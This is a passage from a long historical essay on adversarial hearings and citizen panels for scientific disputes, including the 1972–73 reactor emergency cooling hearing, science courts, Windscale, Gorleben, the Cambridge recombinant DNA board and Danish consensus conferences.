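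On 16 March Murphy ruled that the appointments had probably broken the Act. He suspended them and every vote the new committee had taken, the American College of Physicians' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026) reports. He found that only six of the 15 members then serving appeared to have any meaningful experience with vaccines. He also criticised Kennedy for replacing the old members without the "rigorous screening" that had been usual for decades, according to BioSpace's *Kennedy’s Vaccine Policy Overhaul Stymied by Federal Judge*.

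The Act requires balance in terms of "the functions to be performed" as well as points of view, so Murphy could compare the members' experience with the committee's job. This let him avoid deciding how many seats each opinion deserves, a question that had troubled earlier judges. It is easier for a court to count members who know about vaccines than to decide how much dissent is enough. An official who thought the old committee too uniform could have added one or two qualified critics, as the nuclear regulator did in 1977, without losing the other members' experience.

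The ruling was preliminary, and the government appealed. At a hearing on 6 October 2026, one appeals judge said he could not tell what legal authority the order rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*, reports that the government's lawyer complained that the committee could not meet because the court might also block any new appointments. Almost seven months after Murphy used the balance rule to suspend a committee that was probably unlawful, no balanced committee had replaced it.

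## Cross-examining experts in public

The members of an advisory committee, however carefully chosen, usually decide for themselves which of their doubts to publish. At a public hearing with cross-examination, people who disagree with the experts can ask about those doubts directly. In 1972 and 1973, the Atomic Energy Commission held a very long hearing of this kind on whether the emergency cooling systems in American reactors would work.

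### Emergency cooling and the Idaho tests

A water-cooled reactor holds its uranium in tens of thousands of long, thin fuel rods clad in zirconium alloy. Fission heats the centre of the fuel to about 4,000°F (2,200°C), and high-pressure water flowing between the rods keeps the cladding at about 600°F. If a large pipe breaks, this water escapes. The chain reaction stops without the water, but radioactive decay still produces enough heat to melt the fuel, so the emergency system has to refill the core within a minute or so.

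Emergency cooling could fail if the water never reached the core or if the fuel rods lost their shape. Hot cladding can swell until it blocks the channels between the rods. It also reacts with steam and becomes brittle, so it may shatter when cold water hits it.

Walker and Wellock describe how researchers at the Commission's test station in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model reactor in November and December 1970. The model had an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. The researchers let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected the emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the same break.

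This did not show that a real system would fail. The model had only one cooling loop, while commercial reactors had two to four, which gave the water other ways in. But engineers had used computer programs to help design the real systems, and those programs had not predicted what happened in the model.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory had meanwhile found that cladding could swell by more than 100 per cent, although industry tests had suggested a maximum of 60 per cent. It also became brittle well below 2,700°F, the temperature manufacturers considered safe. In June 1971, before its own task force had finished studying the problem, the Commission issued "interim criteria" for emergency cooling. Owners had to show by calculation that the cladding would stay below 2,300°F (1,260°C) in an accident, that no more than one per cent of it would react with steam or water, and that it would cool before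 it became too brittle to survive. The calculations would use the kind of computer program that the Idaho tests had called into question.

### How the critics gained a hearing

In the spring of 1971 Daniel Ford, a recent economics graduate, was at Harvard studying the costs of electricity when he noticed an announcement in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. It gave any interested group 30 days to ask for a hearing on the Pilgrim reactor at Plymouth, Massachusetts. Ford asked the Boston newspapers to tell their readers. The *Boston Globe* ran a short article but left out the deadline.

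A reporter put Ford in touch with James MacKenzie, a physicist who chaired the Union of Concerned Scientists. The group filed a petition a few hours before the deadline. As an intervenor, it had to take part in the whole proceeding, which might last many months.

The Union heard about the Idaho tests from a Chicago group opposing reactors around Lake Michigan. In July 1971 it published a report concluding that emergency cooling systems were "likely to fail", and two national television networks covered it that evening. In November Ford questioned witnesses at the licensing hearing for the Indian Point 2 reactor, north of New York City. In December the hearing board told the Commission that it had serious doubts about the interim criteria.

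Other licensing boards could now raise the same doubts, so the Commission decided to address the issue in one national hearing. At first it wanted the hearing to be only advisory, but after negotiating with the intervenors' lawyers, it agreed to base its decision on the hearing's record. It still did not let intervenors subpoena documents or witnesses, which they could do in local reactor hearings.

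The hearing opened in January 1972. Ford and Kendall (1974) list the participants as the Commission's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, 18 utilities, and a coalition of 60 citizens' groups that received technical advice from the Union. Commission employees made up the board that took the evidence, and the five commissioners would make the final ruling on criteria they had issued themselves.

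The first argument was over who was qualified to ask questions. Lawyers for the industry objected to Ford because he had never studied physics at college. One board member called him an "instant expert", but the board let him take part provisionally because the Union's physicists had teaching and research to do. Ford lacked the contributory expertise to design a cooling system or run an experiment on one. But to question a witness, he only needed to know the published research well enough to notice when an answer did not match it.

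The Commission's own safety advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, stayed away from the hearing. In a letter to the chairman, *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), the committee maintained that the public should receive its advice only in written consensus reports. Stephen Hanauer, who chaired the task force behind the interim criteria, later admitted under questioning that the three committee members who knew most about emergency cooling had expressed concerns about the criteria, the kind of disagreement that consensus reports can easily hide.

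The intervenors' lawyer, Myron Cherry, obtained many of the Commission's internal documents without a subpoena. After he threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, the Commission overruled its hearing board and released most of the staff memos he had asked for. Other papers reached him by post in unmarked envelopes.

### What the witnesses admitted

The memos showed that some of the Commission's own specialists had opposed the interim criteria before it issued them. Morris Rosen headed the branch that assessed how reactor systems would perform, and Robert Colmar was his deputy. On 1 June 1971 they told the task force that the cooling system's performance "cannot be defined with sufficient assurance to provide a clear basis for licensing".

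At the hearing, Rosen presented an 80-page critique and testified that the Commission was disregarding the advice of a significant part, and probably a majority, of the knowledgeable people available to its regulatory staff. Colmar called the interim criteria "a triumph of hope over reason" and wanted reactors to run at reduced power until there was more experimental evidence.

Cherry asked whether any task force members present could not personally support its official testimony. Norman Lauben reluctantly raised his hand. He explained that if one variable in the calculations were 20 per cent lower, a cooling system that met the criteria might fail to prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses said that an error of that size was within the uncertainty of measurement. Hanauer disagreed with Lauben about whether the criteria were cautious enough, but when Cherry asked which of them understood that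 part of the problem better, he answered that Lauben did.

Philip Rittenhouse, a metallurgist at Oak Ridge, had worked on the fuel-rod experiments that the Commission cancelled. His written testimony was mild, but under questioning he criticised the criteria sharply and said that many colleagues shared his concerns. When asked to support this, he took out a list and read 28 names into the record. The list showed that doubts were widespread, but it could not show how widespread they were, because Rittenhouse named only people he had worked with or talked to and did not say how many others he knew who were satisfied with the criteria.

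The list included William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge. In December 1971 he and his colleagues had written to the Commission that they were "not certain" the criteria would give reasonable assurance of effective cooling. One of Cottrell's superiors then asked for the letter back, claiming it was only a draft, but Cottrell testified that it was not.

Cross-examination revealed more than the written testimony because witnesses had to answer for themselves before anyone could review their words. The pressure to conform was sometimes explicit. One of the Commission's lawyers accidentally gave Ford a sheet of "Hints at Being a Witness", and the tenth hint was "Never disagree with established policy". However, Schlesinger, the Commission's chairman, had telephoned Weinberg to ask that the Oak Ridge staff present their views fully, and Weinberg passed the request on.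 Weinberg also wrote to Schlesinger that he distrusted elaborate calculations that nobody had checked with full-scale experiments.

In April 1972 the questioning turned to Milton Shaw's division, which paid for the safety research. Curtis Haire, who managed reactor safety work for the Commission's contractor in Idaho, testified that Shaw's office reviewed his laboratory's reports before publication. It had made the laboratory remove nearly all discussion of what the failed cooling tests meant for real reactors. The next day Cherry asked Shaw whether his office was censoring the reports. Shaw said yes, in the sense he thought Cherry meant, and defended the practice as a way to keep reports factual and free of speculation. Haire returned to the stand and said he believed Shaw's division wanted to avoid spending time on inquiries from the public.

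Shaw insisted that he had written his own testimony and that the criteria were sound. But when Ford questioned him, he could not recall whether a heat-transfer formula used in the criteria applied to steady conditions or to the rapid changes of an accident. He also could not name any document he had consulted. The trade newsletter *Nucleonics Week* reported that he had been "verbally floored". The exchange was good evidence that Shaw, an administrator, had not studied the criteria closely, but it was little help in judging whether a cooling system would work.

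### Transfers and pressure

The Commission removed Rosen from his post in early January 1972, before he testified, and made him an adviser. He said he had to "consider it as a promotion", and he later left the Commission. Colmar asked for a transfer. After Haire testified, his employer, Aerojet Nuclear, moved him to a job in "program development". Officials denied this was a reprisal, but Aerojet's president had warned that employees whose comments damaged the company's relationship with the Commission might lose their positions.

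Shaw insisted on a similar rule at Oak Ridge, according to a member of Weinberg's staff cited in *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*. Weinberg could protect people who had displeased Shaw only by moving them to parts of the laboratory that Shaw did not control. Any one of these transfers could have had an innocent explanation, but anyone deciding whether to testify would have noticed the pattern.

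This was the main reason the outsiders were useful. Henry Kendall, the Union's chief technical critic, said the Oak Ridge scientists knew more than he did, and the problem was that "they are not heard". He could speak freely because the Commission could not transfer him. Kendall himself faced nearly two weeks of cross-examination in August 1972. A lawyer for Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, announced that he would discredit Kendall with questions from 24 technical disciplines, but gave up after two.

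### The 1973 criteria

In autumn 1972, before the hearing had ended, the Commission told its local boards to disregard emergency cooling and proceed with licensing 17 new plants. It argued that the country needed the electricity and that the plants were safe enough. Kendall concluded that the hearing's outcome was already decided and that its main purpose had been to get the issue out of the way.

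In their closing statements, all the manufacturers except General Electric asked for weaker criteria. Kendall and Ford argued that the Commission had no basis for licensing water-cooled reactors. The regulatory staff proposed rules slightly stricter than the interim ones, and the commissioners adopted the staff's proposal essentially unchanged on 28 December 1973.

The final criteria lowered the maximum cladding temperature from 2,300°F to 2,200°F (1,204°C). They also replaced the vague requirement that cladding must not become too brittle with a limit on oxidation, which could consume no more than 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness at any point. Kendall called the staff's changes largely "cosmetic". He had a point about the temperature, which fell by only 100°F, and the new rules still relied on computer calculations that nobody had tested at full scale.

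But the evidence behind the two limits was much better than before, and most of it came from the laboratory whose scientists had objected. *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) traces both limits through the hearing's documents to experiments at Oak Ridge. The metallurgist D. O. Hobson heated pieces of cladding in steam, cooled them suddenly in water, then crushed short rings cut from them to see whether they would bend or snap.

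Six samples snapped without bending after only two minutes at 2,400°F, even though more of their original metal remained than in some samples heated to lower temperatures. Above about 2,200°F, the metal under the oxide absorbs so much oxygen that it becomes brittle too, so a limit on oxidation alone would not have been enough. The 17 per cent figure came from comparing several sets of tests. Below that level of oxidation, every ring that Hobson crushed slowly at more than 275°F, roughly the temperature of the water refilling the core, could still bend at least slightly.

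The commissioners also had results from tests in which heated cladding survived sudden cooling. They found these encouraging but would not base the limits on them, because nobody could predict all the stresses on a fuel rod in a real accident. The critics had wanted this kind of caution. The commissioners also noted a "remarkable uniformity of opinion" about the 17 per cent limit, including among most of the industry.

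Later experiments confirmed that the two limits together protect new cladding. But Hache and Chung also found that cladding which has absorbed a lot of hydrogen can become brittle before it reaches 17 per cent oxidation. This can happen in fuel that has spent a long time in a reactor, and nobody at the hearing seems to have known about it. At a 2007 NRC meeting about revising the rules, a speaker pointed out that regulators had relied on the same two numbers for more than 30 years.

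The critics failed to get existing reactors shut down. The campaigner Ralph Nader, who had joined Ford and Kendall, went to court over 20 plants judged by the interim criteria. Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975) records that an appeals court upheld the Commission's refusal to close them or reduce their power.

### Right about uncertainty, wrong about danger

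The full-system tests that Weinberg had wanted began several years later at the Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor in Idaho. According to the Idaho National Engineering Lab's *Quick look report on LOFT nuclear experiment L2-2*, the first test with a nuclear core took place on 9 December 1978 and simulated a complete break in a large inlet pipe. Water soon rewetted the fuel rods and limited their temperature. *Analysis of LOFT loss-of-coolant experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* found the same result in a second test and concluded that it was also likely in a large commercial reactor.

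A later test, L2-5, was more severe. The operators switched off the main pumps within a second of the break and delayed the emergency water, which prevented the early cooling seen in the previous tests. The cladding reached about 1,480°F (805°C), more than 700°F below the legal limit. According to the experiment's report, the emergency water had cooled the whole core by 65 seconds after the break, and NRC records show no evidence of damage to the core. The reactor produced 50 megawatts of heat, about a sixtieth as much as a large commercial one, so engineers still had to extrapolate. But it had a working nuclear core and was a far better model than the one that had started the dispute.

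These results suggest that the Union was wrong in 1971 when it called the emergency systems "likely to fail", at least for the large pipe breaks at the centre of the dispute. But Rosen, Colmar and Weinberg had claimed only that nobody had enough evidence to be confident that the systems would work, which was true in 1972 regardless of what later tests showed.

Kendall and Ford made both claims at different times. The stronger one was easier to put in a headline, and it persisted after the evidence no longer supported it. The physicist Bernard Cohen complained in *Nuclear Power* that neither the Union nor the media publicised the successful tests. For years afterwards he met young activists who were eager to explain why emergency cooling could never work. Cohen campaigned for nuclear power and gives the wrong year for the Union's founding, so he is not the best guide to its history. But his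 complaint is fair, because a group that raises an alarm should also tell its supporters when tests go well.

The doubts did lead to better research. Cohen himself writes that the government responded with a research programme costing hundreds of millions of dollars. An NRC account of its safety research also cites the hearing as a major reason loss-of-coolant accidents received the most attention, although they were only one of about 47 kinds of initiating event that safety reports analysed.

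That concentration meant that other risks got less scrutiny. The dispute was mainly about whether emergency water would reach the core after a large pipe broke, but the accident at Three Mile Island began with a small leak, a risk that the 1978 review group had accused the regulator of neglecting. The emergency system started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and cut back the flow, and about half the core melted. Cross-examination can show that an expert's answer is weak, but it is less likely to reveal that both sides are focusing on the wrong question.

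### A court of scientists

The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz wanted to keep adversarial questioning but have neutral scientists give the verdict. In *Proposal for an Institution for Scientific Judgment* (*Science*, 1967), he argued that governments should separate the scientific part of a decision from the political part, separate the advocates from the judges, and publish the judges' findings. In 1976, a presidential advisory task force he chaired turned this into a detailed plan for a "science court".

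Under the plan, each side would have a case manager who listed the factual claims its argument depended on. The other side could accept or challenge each claim. A mediator would try to narrow the differences, much as Allan Mazur had done by post in the dispute over high-voltage lines. The case managers would then argue over the claims still contested and cross-examine each other's experts. The judges would be respected scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the dispute. They would rule only on the facts and would not recommend a policy.

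The best-known attempt to hold a science court never got as far as a hearing. In 1977 the governor of Minnesota, Rudy Perpich, proposed one to settle a fight between farmers and two electricity cooperatives that were building a high-voltage line across their land. The cooperatives were willing to discuss health and safety but refused to stop construction. The farmers also wanted to debate whether anyone needed the line and why it had to cross farmland. The two sides never agreed on terms, the cooperatives finished the line, and protesters later toppled more than a dozen of its towers. Barry Casper, a physicist, and Paul Wellstone, a political scientist who supported the farmers, told the story in *Powerline* (1981).

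Restricting the court to health effects would have made its task easier, but it would also have left out the farmers' main objections. The farmers had little reason to accept a verdict on health if the cooperatives could treat it as settling the whole dispute.

### Windscale and Gorleben

Britain used a judge instead. In 1977 British Nuclear Fuels, a state-owned company, wanted to build a plant at Windscale in north-west England to reprocess used reactor fuel, separating out the uranium and plutonium for reuse. The environment secretary ordered a public inquiry under planning law. Mr Justice Parker, a High Court judge, heard evidence for 100 days with the help of two technical assessors.

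The objectors, who included Friends of the Earth and the government of the Isle of Man, could cross-examine the company's witnesses at length. Parker could summon witnesses and order people to produce documents, a power the American critics had lacked. But the objectors had to pay for their own lawyers and experts. One of the assessors, Sir Edward Pochin, had also chaired the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose dose limits some of the objectors disputed. He was well qualified to explain those limits, but it was less clear that he could judge independently whether they were adequate.

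Parker's report, published in 1978, rejected nearly all the objectors' main arguments and recommended approving the plant, and Parliament then voted for it. Many objectors felt that Parker had dismissed their evidence instead of weighing it. In *Rationality and Ritual* (1982), the sociologist Brian Wynne argued that the inquiry had treated a conflict over values and trust in institutions as a factual dispute that a judge could settle.

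Later events supported the objectors on one point, their doubt that Britain would need the plutonium, which was meant partly for future fast breeder reactors. The plant opened in 1994, the year Britain shut down its last experimental fast reactor. The inquiry had given the company's forecasts more credit than they deserved, though this doesn't show that Parker misjudged the safety evidence.

In West Germany, a company owned by electricity utilities applied to build a nuclear reprocessing plant and waste store at Gorleben, in Lower Saxony. The state's conservative premier, Ernst Albrecht, commissioned about 20 critical scientists, most of them from abroad, to examine the company's safety report at the state's expense. They wrote a long assessment, and in spring 1979 they debated it in Hanover with experts who supported the project. The physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker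 chaired the hearing.

The critics had months to study the design, and the state covered their expenses. But they had no legal power to demand further documents, and Albrecht made the decision. In May he announced that such a plant could in principle be safe enough, but that building it was not politically feasible. He also asked for safer designs, including a store for used fuel that would stay cool without pumps.

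It is hard to tell how much the hearing influenced him. The hearing opened on 28 March 1979, the day of the Three Mile Island accident, and a few days later about 100,000 people demonstrated against the project in Hanover. The accident and the demonstration may explain why he stopped the plant. The request for a different fuel store, with passive cooling, looks more like a result of the technical criticism, because demonstrators were unlikely to ask for such a specific design change.

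| Hearing | Who pays the critics | Who may demand documents | Who rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cooling hearing, 1972–73 | Critics and environmental groups | The critics had no subpoena power and relied on the threat of a lawsuit and on leaks | The five commissioners, on their own criteria |
| Science court, 1976 plan | Public funds, for both sides | Nobody, because taking part is voluntary | Scientists from neighbouring fields, on facts only |
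| Windscale, 1977 | The objectors | The judge | The judge recommends; the government and Parliament decide |
| Gorleben, 1979 | The state government | Nobody | The state premier |

None of these designs gave critics all three of public money, access to internal documents and an independent judge. The American hearing had the weakest formal design, yet it revealed the most about disagreement among experts. Critics there could quote memos and question the people who had written them. A science court without the power to demand documents might never have learned of Rosen's memo or Cottrell's letter.

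### Does cross-examination suit science?

Many critics of the science court doubted that anyone could separate facts from values as neatly as Kantrowitz proposed, because a claim that emergency cooling "works", like a claim that a reactor is "safe enough", includes a judgement about acceptable risk. Kantrowitz's supporters could reply that judges do not need a perfect separation. The 1972 hearing established that cladding becomes brittle under certain conditions, which people could accept whatever they thought of nuclear power. The same method could not settle whether 17 new plants should open before anyone had tested a full cooling system.

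Another worry is that adversarial hearings reward confidence. A lawyer can make an honest scientist look evasive, and each side has an incentive to choose witnesses who never admit doubt. The cooling hearing only partly supports this worry. Shaw, one of the most confident witnesses, did the most damage to his own side, while Lauben became more credible by explaining exactly what he was unsure about. But this happened because the critics were trying to prove uncertainty, so every admission of doubt helped them. If they had needed to prove that reactors were dangerous, the same admissions could have hurt their case.

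Unequal resources are a more practical problem. By the end of the hearings, Kendall and Ford had spent about $200,000. They had raised much of it themselves, and environmental groups also contributed. This was a small fraction of what the utilities stood to lose from a month's delay to their new reactors. By August 1972 the transcript was more than 19,000 pages long, and few volunteers could have kept up with it. Kendall could, partly because he had inherited money.

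Public funding is the obvious remedy, but opponents object that it pays people to cause delay and lets officials decide which critics deserve support. Thomas Berger, the judge who led a Canadian inquiry into a proposed Arctic gas pipeline in the 1970s, found a reasonable answer. He recommended public money for groups that represented an interest the inquiry needed to hear, had a record of concern for that interest, could not pay for themselves, and would account for what they spent. These conditions did not require him to judge in advance whether a group was right. Ontario went further in 1988 with a law that could make the developer pay, but let the law expire in 1996.

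The United States was less willing to do this for nuclear power. Congress allowed the Federal Trade Commission to fund participants in some of its rule-making hearings from 1975. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to pay intervenors in 1976, and Congress later prohibited it from doing so. Withholding funds saved money and perhaps some time, but the regulator then had to rely on critics who could afford to appear.

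The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk revived the idea of a science court in *Politics and Expertise* (2021), with changes that address some of these objections. Experts with rival views would still present their cases and face questioning, but a jury of ordinary citizens would judge them instead of a panel of scientists. The jury would consider what to do as well as what the evidence shows. Pamuk thinks scientists' choices about which risks to study and how much proof to require involve values, and that cross-examination can help citizens see those choices.

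Her design would have suited the Minnesota farmers better, because they could have argued about whether the line was needed. It also avoids asking one group of scientists to judge a neighbouring group. But a jury might still favour the more persuasive speaker over the better evidence, and it would depend on the advocates to find the right documents and witnesses. Lauben's doubt about a 20 per cent change in one variable mattered because Cherry and Ford had learned enough to ask about it. Jurors could follow such an exchange but would be unlikely to start one without help.

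## Citizen panels that question the experts

Members of a citizen panel read, hear witnesses, question experts and then write a recommendation. They do more of the work themselves than the jurors in Zeynep Pamuk's science court, who would judge a case that rival advocates had prepared. Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, set up a citizen panel in 1976 to review experiments that the biologists at Asilomar had expected scientists to regulate on their own.

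### The Cambridge hearings

The NIH rules that grew out of Asilomar sorted experiments into four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, which resembled a biological warfare laboratory, with incinerated waste and compulsory showers. The rules bound only scientists with NIH grants (Berger, 1978, *Government Regulation of the Pursuit of Knowledge*).

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, with restricted access and lower air pressure inside than out. In February 1976 it advertised a public meeting about the construction in the classified pages of a local newspaper. According to Scheffler, the notice mentioned "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" but not recombinant DNA. Few people came. But some Harvard biologists objected to the laboratory, and in June a Boston weekly ran a cover story headed "Biohazards at Harvard". Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of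 Cambridge, who had fought the university for years over parking and land, called a hearing.

The council met before an overflowing room on 23 June, the day the NIH released its rules. Vellucci told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were laypeople, according to a transcript of MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976). The scientists who testified included Mark Ptashne of Harvard, Maxine Singer of the NIH, and two critics of the research, Ruth Hubbard of Harvard and Jonathan King of MIT.

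At a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted five to four for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments and asked for a review board. Work at lower containment levels continued. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers on both sides. A university should not choose its own critics, though the group making the complaint opposed the research.

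### A board without scientists from either side

The city manager, James Sullivan, had to appoint the board. Some people advised him to combine supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens. In his letter to the council of 6 August, Sullivan (1976) rejected this because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He told reporters it would be a "debating society", according to Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*. Others wanted a board of biologists and geneticists. Sullivan rejected that too, because scientists disagreed about the hazards and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without "preconceived views".

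The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did the opposite a year later by putting a critic and a defender of its accident study on the same panel. Each choice suited the panel's task. The nuclear reviewers had to check a calculation, which required contributory expertise, while the Cambridge board had to advise whether a city should accept a risk that experts disagreed about.

Sullivan's letter names nine residents, with Francis Comunale, the city's health commissioner, as chairman. The others were Daniel Hayes, a former mayor who ran a business; a former councillor; a structural engineer; a nurse and social worker; a nun who worked for a hospital's board; a member of a neighbourhood committee; a physician; and Sheldon Krimsky, who taught environmental policy at Tufts University. Comunale then gave up his vote because the board was to report to him, a possible conflict of interest. That left eight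 voting members, four men and four women, led by Hayes. Accounts of the case therefore mention both eight and nine members.

The panel members were closer to the subject than the word "layman" suggests. The physician, John Brusch, was a certified specialist in infectious disease, the kind of expert the Asilomar organisers had largely failed to invite. Scheffler describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People, so Sullivan had not entirely avoided people with views. Krimsky later wrote much of the history of the case, and reviewers of his book accused him of bias.

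The board could hire consultants, ask for laboratory plans, and request reports from the universities' own safety committees. It had two months but took more than four, and the council extended its moratorium while the board worked. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation. The witnesses ranged from NIH officials to laboratory technicians, and the members questioned both supporters and opponents.

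In comments printed by Park and Thacher, Krimsky recalled that many assurances of safety depended on analogy or on extrapolation from few data. Some members also doubted that a test done under ideal conditions would predict what happened in a working laboratory. People without training in genetics can raise both objections if they have enough time to find out what a claim is based on.

### The conditions

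In January 1977 the board reported unanimously that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH rules, with extra conditions:

- Each institution had to write a manual of procedures and train all its laboratory staff.
- Its safety committee had to include a representative of the technicians and a resident with no tie to the institution, approved by the city's health board.
- P3 experiments had to use "EK2" bacteria, weakened strains that rarely survive outside the laboratory.
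- Researchers had to check that these strains were pure and test the resulting organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
- Institutions had to try to detect whether the organisms survived in laboratory workers, including in their intestines.
- They had to investigate any unusual illness among those workers and report it to the city.

The council voted nine to nothing on 7 February to make these conditions law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) also created a city committee to review proposals and inspect laboratories. It set a fine of $200 a day, let the health commissioner close a laboratory that broke the rules, and banned any experiment that needed stricter containment than P3 with EK2 bacteria. Vellucci's amendment to ban all the research failed, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

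Scientists on both sides praised the board. The Harvard biologist George Wald, who opposed the research, said it had "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported it, said he was impressed. His one reservation was the EK2 rule, which he thought was strict enough for P4 work. He did not believe any other NIH-funded site applied it to P3 work. Hayes replied that the NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3 laboratories, and that the rule would cause researchers little trouble (both remarks are in Dalton, *DNA, Eventually*).

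David Baltimore of MIT complained to the provost that the city had forbidden research that the NIH allowed. Melvin Chalfen, the new health commissioner, accepted that many biologists felt handicapped, but answered that if suitably safe organisms did not exist, scientists had a reason to create them.

Like the scientists at Asilomar, the board overestimated the risk, and the NIH began relaxing its rules within two years. Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, reports that Harvard never used the new laboratory for P3 experiments, because by the time it was finished, Ptashne could do them in an ordinary one. Leber argues that historians and activists turned the case into a myth of public participation, when the ordinance mostly followed the federal rules.

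That is true of the containment levels, but the city added enforcement. The Economist's *One city's concern* put the delay to research at seven months. In return, Cambridge had rules that also covered private companies, which the NIH could not regulate. When the biotechnology company Biogen was looking for an American site in 1980, one of its executives preferred Cambridge because "the battle has been fought" there, while neighbouring towns were still uncertain. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had passed their own rules.

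Park and Thacher admired the board but warned that this way of choosing its members was unreliable. The method worked because Sullivan appointed independent people, and another official might have appointed friends of the university or the mayor.

### The Danish consensus conference

Denmark made the procedure less dependent on one official. In 1987 its Board of Technology, a public body that advised Parliament, held its first consensus conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. The Board borrowed the format from American medical conferences in which a panel of specialists judged a treatment, but replaced the specialists with laypeople.

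In the method's later form, the organisers advertise for volunteers and pick about 14 who differ in age, sex, education, occupation and region. The panel spends two weekends reading about the subject and writing its own questions for the experts. It then helps to choose the experts from the organisers' list, and it can ask for kinds of expert that the list lacks. The conference lasts three or four days. The experts answer in public, the panel questions them further, and its members withdraw to write a report. Before the panel presents the report, the experts may correct errors of fact but may not change its conclusions.

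The panel writes its questions before the witnesses are chosen, so the questions influence which fields the witnesses come from. A Danish panel that asks who will own a modified seed needs a lawyer or an economist, even if the organisers had thought mainly of biologists.

The Danish parliament did not have to follow the panels' advice, but sometimes did. After the 1987 conference, it excluded projects on animals from the country's first national biotechnology research programme. After a 1989 conference on food irradiation, it decided to allow the method only for dried spices. It is hard to know how much the panels influenced these decisions, since many Danish politicians already had doubts about both technologies.

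### Britain's "GM Nation?"

The British government tried to involve far more people. Before deciding whether farmers could grow genetically modified crops commercially, it paid for a national debate called "GM Nation?", which an independent steering board ran for about six weeks in June and July 2003. The board organised six large public meetings, and councils and local groups held the rest. The organisers estimated that about 20,000 people attended some 675 meetings in all, and about 37,000 returned a questionnaire.

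The meetings were open to anyone, so they mostly attracted people who already cared about the issue. In more than half of the questionnaires, respondents said that Britain should never grow the crops. The six main meetings had no panel of experts to question. Participants watched a film and discussed a booklet of arguments for and against, so it was difficult for them to find out how good the evidence for any argument was.

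The steering board had expected the audience at the open meetings to be unrepresentative, so it also recruited 77 people who had not been active on the issue. They met in ten small groups, spent two weeks researching the subject on their own, and met again. At first they were less hostile than the people at the open meetings and saw more possible benefits, for example in medicine. But the organisers reported that the participants' doubts about the crops grew stronger as they learned more.

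Tom Horlick-Jones and colleagues observed the debate and published an independent evaluation, *A Deliberative Future?* (2004). They judged that the debate had correctly identified the public's main worries but had exaggerated how many people were firmly opposed. They also thought the organisers had too little time and money. In a representative survey that members of the team ran that summer, about 36 per cent of people opposed genetically modified food, 13 per cent supported it, and roughly 40 per cent neither supported nor opposed it. The survey had fewer than 1,400 respondents, but it was a better guide to British opinion than the debate's 37,000 questionnaires, which came from people who had chosen to take part.

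| Design | Who picks the citizens | Who picks the witnesses | What they may ask | Must anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, 1976 | The city manager | The board | Whether P3 research could harm public health in the city | No, but the moratorium forced the council to decide something |
| Danish consensus conference | The organisers, from volunteers | The panel, largely from the organisers' list | Anything on the topic; the panel writes the questions | No |
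| "GM Nation?" open meetings | People choose to come | Local organisers; no expert panel at the main meetings | Anything about the crops | No, but the government promised a reply |
| "GM Nation?" recruited groups | Recruiters, for a mixed group | Nobody; members look for information themselves | Anything about the crops | No |

### Juries on gene editing

Citizens' juries are the usual format for newer questions about editing human genes. The Australian Citizens' Jury on Genome Editing, part of a project that ran from 2020 to 2022, asked under what conditions human genome editing might be acceptable. This question was wider than the one Sullivan gave his board, which had to set aside the "philosophical issues" of genetic research as beyond its task. The Australian researchers consulted scientists, clinicians, ethicists and lawyers separately, and combined the results in policy advice titled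 *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy*.

The 21 members of a British citizens' jury in 2022 were all chosen from people with personal or family experience of inherited conditions. Most voted to ask the government to consider changing the law to allow the editing of human embryos. They knew better than most people what it is like to live with such conditions, but they also had more to gain from a treatment. Their vote is therefore good evidence of what affected families want after hearing the arguments, but not of what the country would want.

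Researchers in South Africa planned an online panel. Their protocol, *A virtual deliberative public engagement study on heritable genome editing*, argues that polls are not enough for such a technical subject, because people need a chance to reason together before giving their opinion.

### How much opinions change

Deliberation does not reliably make people more favourable to a technology. In 2008 American researchers ran panels modelled on the Danish conferences at six sites, where 74 people discussed technologies for enhancing human abilities. The share who were at least somewhat certain that the technologies would bring benefits fell from 82 per cent before the panels to 66 per cent afterwards.

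Citizen panels do not always reach agreement. *A citizens' jury on euthanasia/assisted dying* describes 15 jurors, most of whom favoured a change in the law at the start, with some uncertain and one opposed. By the end, nine were firmly in favour, one was unsure, and five were firmly against, four of whom had started out supportive or uncertain. A report giving only the majority's view would have left out this growth in opposition.

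A single evening of expert discussion may do little to change people's views. *Predicting Public Attitudes Toward Gene Editing of Germlines* reports that 57 audience members seemed slightly more willing to accept changes to embryos after an expert discussion of gene editing at a Sydney science festival. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few people, the survey could have detected only a large shift.

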